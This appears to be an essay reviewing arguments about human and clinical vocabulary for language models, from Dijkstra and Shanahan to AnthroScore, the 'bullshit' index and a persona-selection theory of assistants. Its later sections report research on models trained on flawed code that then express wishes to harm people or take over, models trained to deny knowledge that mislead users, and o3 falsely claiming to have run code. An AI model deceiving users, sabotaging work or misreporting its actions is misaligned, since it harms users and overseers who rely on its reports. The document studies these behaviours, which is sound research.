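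A clinical word can imply that a program has an ability, even though nobody uses the word wishfully, since it names a failure. "Hallucination" can imply that the program perceives, and "confabulation" that it has memories. McDermott's test works here too. A developer who called invented court cases "failure G0034" would have to describe plainly what the program does when it produces them.

The usual defence of these terms is that experts know they are shorthand. Mitchell answers that shorthand can still mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think. Her examples, such as a DeepMind researcher saying what AlphaGo "thought" during a match, show that experts talk this way, but she does not measure whether it changed their thinking.

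In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), the computer scientist Dijkstra described watching a film of a dividing amoeba with a hundred other scientists, who all sighed with relief when the two halves broke apart. He argued that the danger of describing a thing in human terms is that we "lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture".

Dijkstra also claimed in the talk that human terms had led programmers to a bad method. When engineers say that one part of a network "wants to talk to" another, they imagine themselves inside the machine, following events through time. They then have to consider every order in which the events could happen. Three messages can arrive in 6 orders and ten messages in more than 3.6 million, so they miss cases and their designs are full of bugs. Dijkstra preferred to reason about a program's text as a mathematical object, without imagining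 it running. He also said that a group of computer scientists had wasted several years on a distinction between the "responsibilities" of a component and the "obligations" of its environment.

In Dijkstra's account, the word led the group to a method that wasted effort, which is the critics' whole argument. The only evidence is his own testimony, and he had a rival method to promote. He doesn't name the group or say what it would have done if it had used other words. He also warned that human terms could easily ruin the American computer industry, but the industry has since prospered.

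### Belief and role-play

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is more permissive. It treats saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park" as harmless, because nobody takes such talk seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. By this standard, a human term becomes harmful when it leads someone to try a remedy that would work only on a person. The standard is harder to apply to language models because some remedies meant for people also work on them. Telling a model to "think step by step" improved its reasoning, and Shanahan finds the temptation to see such a system as human-like almost overwhelming.

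Shanahan separates the bare model, which only predicts the next words, from the system built around it. The bare model makes this prediction in the same way whether someone asks who first walked on the Moon or where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, so the process does not separate fact from fiction.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the conclusion some readers drew from this, that chatbots are "just" predictors and could never have beliefs. The word "belief" normally applies to creatures that can look inside a pot and change what they say about whether it is full. It needs fewer caveats as a system gains cameras, web access or a robot body. The same should hold for clinical words. A program can misperceive only if it takes input from the world, so "hallucination" fits errors in speech transcription better than errors in answers from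 memory. An agent that can look things up could also ignore what it finds, which would be closer to delusion.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest treating a chatbot as playing a part, so that writers can keep human terms without taking them literally. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) accepts "LaMDA is in pain", said of a Google chatbot, as shorthand for a statement about a fiction in which LaMDA is in pain. "The chatbot is deluded" would likewise be shorthand for a statement about a fiction in which the chatbot is deluded. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still recommends this approach, while leaving open whether a machine could have a mind.

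Treating a chatbot's output as role-play also gives investigators a way to distinguish between kinds of false statement. People say false things because they are mistaken, lying or making things up. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot can imitate all three and that its behaviour shows which one it is imitating. If it is making things up, its answers will vary when the user regenerates them. If it is imitating a mistaken person, its answers will stay the same. For example, a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as the champions. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer may also be consistent, but it has to tell different lies to a buyer who knows the car's age and a buyer who knows its mileage, so an investigator can expose it by playing both buyers. Semantic entropy relies on the same link between invention and varied answers,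 and neither method requires a clinical word.

Shanahan and colleagues mainly described models before post-training, and said it was unclear how further training affects their account. They also warned against taking comfort in the idea that a chatbot is only playing a role, since a user who has sent money to a real account gains little from learning that the chatbot was playing a swindler.

### Counting human terms in research papers

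Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, tried to measure how common human terms have become. They used AnthroScore, which Cheng and others had introduced in 2024. The software hides the name of the technology in a sentence and has RoBERTa, an older language model, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

*A* = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

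If RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.03, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. With 0.01 for the human pronouns and 0.10 for "it", the score is about −2.3. A sentence that scores above zero counts as anthropomorphic, and Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

They applied this to 158,847 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts on language processing, the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates, and traditional subjects such as syntax had the lowest.

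One sentence is enough to qualify an abstract, so the 48% is weak evidence of how heavily any paper relies on human terms. The score also depends on pronouns and doesn't count clinical words, so a sentence about lowering a system's hallucination rate could easily score below zero. "Hallucinate" is among the 20 verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences, but so are "achieve", "train" and "require", which have little to do with psychology.

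The counts also do not show that vocabulary influences the choice of remedy. They would look the same if every researcher had picked a remedy first and a vocabulary afterwards. The data could support a better test, which would check whether high-scoring and low-scoring papers on the same failure propose different remedies.

### Five assumptions behind the words

Ibrahim and Cheng think the vocabulary matters less than the assumptions beneath it, and they identify one at each stage of a model's life:

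| Stage | Assumption | What it has produced | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods suit models best | Reasoning written out in words | Reasoning in the model's internal activity |
| Alignment | A safe model must reason about human values | RLHF, written principles | Fixed limits on behaviour, borrowed from control engineering |
| Testing | Models should take tests like those for people | Standardised exams | Tests designed around how models fail |
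| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human judgements and motives | "Hallucination", "sycophancy", "deception" | Treating the behaviour as simulation |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat windows | Structured forms and guided steps |

Some of the alternatives have evidence behind them. Ibrahim and Cheng cite work by Hewitt and colleagues, who got models to follow instructions without training them on instructions. They also cite McCoy and colleagues, who found that a model's failures depend on how probable the task and the example are, even if the model was trained to reason. Exams written for people aren't designed to detect this weakness.

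Other examples from Ibrahim and Cheng are less convincing. They say that developers split text into tokens in ways that feel natural to people, but a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K, which no reader would find natural. They also say that people call an output a hallucination when it isn't useful, whether or not it is correct. But Judge Castel found that *Varghese* didn't exist, and that finding didn't depend on whether it was useful.

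They argue that psychological framing "may constrain our solution space", and give the example of trying to cure sycophancy with prompts about independence or self-assertion. Experiments by Bhalla and Gligorić lend this some support. Telling a model not to be sycophantic worked less well than giving it a procedure for weighing the user's claim.

But Ibrahim and Cheng don't test the claim, and their research counts against a strong version of it. Ibrahim led the study that traced extra errors to warmly worded training examples, and Cheng helped develop the conversational account of agreement. Both used the term "sycophancy" and still looked well beyond the model's character. Perhaps people who write about the dangers of a framing resist it better than most. Ibrahim and Cheng also credit human comparisons with inspiring RLHF and step-by-step reasoning, so by their own account such comparisons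 have added remedies too. They object only to the field's heavy reliance on these comparisons, and want researchers to use other approaches as well.

### Replacing the clinical words with "bullshit"

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) propose "bullshit" as a blunter replacement for "hallucination" and "confabulation". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who keeps track of it to hide it. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, which, unlike hard bullshit, doesn't require an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They argue that the clinical words make false answers look like lapses, although the model produces its true answers by the same process. They also warn that talk of hallucination suggests solutions that might not work.

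If everything a chatbot writes is bullshit, however, the word doesn't distinguish Einstein's real birthday from an invented date, and an engineer needs to know what makes them different. The word naturally leads users to distrust the output and check it, which is sound advice whatever the failure is called. For developers, it suggests that little will help until a program cares about truth, yet retrieval and instructions that permit "I don't know" both reduce false answers without making the program care. The default refusal that researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku is also hard to reconcile with total indifference to truth.

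Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, made indifference measurable. Their index compares the probability a model gives to a statement with whether it asserts the statement to the user:

index = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the two likely statements and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it instead asserts the statements at 0.9 and 0.2 and denies the other two, *r* falls to 0.14 and the index rises to 0.86. A model that consistently denied likely statements and asserted unlikely ones would also score close to zero, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

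Liang and colleagues found that RLHF made bullshit worse. Their finding gives developers a reason to examine what human feedback rewards, which Sharma and colleagues had already studied under the name "sycophancy".

The word "bullshit" is therefore open to the same objection as the clinical words. A bullshitter is a kind of person, and "indifferent" suggests something that could have cared. The definition of soft bullshit leaves out intention, just as technical definitions of hallucination leave out perception, but most readers will still take both words in their ordinary sense. The index would work just as well under a plain name, such as the gap between a model's probabilities and its assertions.

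### Assistants as characters

All these critics stress that a model works very differently from a person. Marks and colleagues accept this, but their persona selection model gives a reason to expect human terms to predict what an assistant does. If Linda, a character in a story, asks David for a reference for a job he also wants, a model has to represent David's wishes to continue the story well. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues apply human terms to this character, much as a literary critic discusses Hamlet's motives, but think it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network itself.

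When researchers trained models to put security flaws into code, the models also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. One theory that supports describing models in human terms is that this training moves a model towards the kind of character who would sabotage code without being asked, and such a character is more likely to be malicious.

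Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as an honest one to write the flawed code. One example multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of about 9%. A second example raises it to about 50%. If the user had asked for flawed code, an honest character would be just as likely to write it, so the example would not be evidence of malice and the probability would stay at 1%. Consistent with this, models no longer became broadly misaligned when researchers added such requests to the training prompts, although the code was the same.

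Other evidence comes from training a model on descriptions of an assistant. When researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, the model answered in German when told to be Pangolin, even though the training data contained no examples of German replies. Inside GPT-4o, the pattern of activity that most strongly controlled misbehaviour also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Persona vectors fit the theory too, because the same pattern governs a trait whether a prompt or further training brought it out.

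### How far the theory reaches

Models also make mistakes that no person would, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this with a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have meant the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. They attribute the strange mistakes to the novelist's counterpart, the network, which lacks the ability to play its character properly. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because human-like behaviour counts in its favour while inhuman behaviour is attributed to a lack of skill. To test the theory properly, its proponents would have to specify in advance which errors belong to the character.

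They are unsure how complete the theory is, and report an experiment that casts doubt on its simplest version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written in the user's voice, saying that the user would pose a dice problem if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the version before post-training typically produced each about equally often. Something like the Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

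An appendix describes a case where a moral word such as "lying" would mislead. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the assistant misleads its users although no character is lying. Trying to make the character more honest would not address the cause, which is the switch between characters.

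### What it implies for clinical words

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to have familiar causes such as paranoia or resentment, but they don't discuss mental disorders. Their theory implies that an assistant could imitate a disorder described in its training text. If developers trained one to make a few grandiose claims, it might also start leaping between ideas and boasting of needing no rest, because people describe these symptoms together when they write about mania. Calling the behaviour manic would then let developers predict symptoms that they would miss from a plain description of the training examples.

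However, the model would imitate what people write, including their errors. If enough of its training text confused schizophrenia with split personality, the character might too. Popular accounts of a disorder would then predict the model's behaviour better than a psychiatrist could. An imitated patient might also recover after an imitated therapy, since patients in stories often do. Schulz and Scheuber treat this imitation as an obstacle to learning about people, but a developer who only wants to predict the model can use it.

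The theory separates the failures called hallucinations into different kinds. When a model hasn't learned an obscure birthday, the gap is in the model that writes the Assistant character, and a clinical word for the character adds nothing. Whether the Assistant then guesses or admits it doesn't know is closer to a character trait. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A human programmer could say that truthfully, so the model may have been imitating one. Documents about the user's question wouldn't help with this, but training text about what the Assistant is might.

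Marks and colleagues warn that training an assistant to hide its instructions by denying that it has any may make it more willing to lie in general. They consider "I can't say" a safer response. By the same reasoning, developers who teach a model to say "I don't know" should use questions it really can't answer.

Clinical words might affect the failures themselves. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, and that descriptions of good behaviour made it better. Articles that call AI models delusional, and case reports that diagnose them, become training text for later models, but whether clinical labels have this effect is untested. As a remedy, Anthropic already trains models on stories in which AI systems behave admirably, and Marks and colleagues say their theory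 recommends this. Their account is some evidence that a human comparison can lead to a remedy, although the comparison here is with a role model, not a patient.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could test whether a diagnosis helps predict a model's behaviour by inventing a disorder. They could add documents to the model's training that describe a syndrome whose symptoms have no natural connection, such as overusing semicolons, distrusting maps and misremembering birthdays. They would then train the model to show one symptom and check for the others. If the others appeared, the diagnosis would predict behaviour that the training examples alone could not. If the model showed only the symptom it was trained on, the critics' preference for plain descriptions would have more support.

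To study ordinary false answers, researchers could ask one model the same obscure questions while it plays a careful archivist and then a boastful uncle. If both characters guessed equally often, that would support the critics, because the errors would then depend on what the training text contained. If the uncle guessed where the archivist abstained, the defenders would have a case for treating guessing as a trait. Simhi and colleagues found that models that could reliably answer a question got it wrong when the user was a child with a school project. This result is suggestive, but the experiment changed the whole setting rather than the Assistant's character.

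Later models may also help settle the question. Marks and colleagues expect longer post-training to give models more chances to acquire goals that belong to no character, which would make human terms less useful for predicting their behaviour. Their impression is that the theory did not weaken during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. A record of predictions made before each new model's release would be better evidence.
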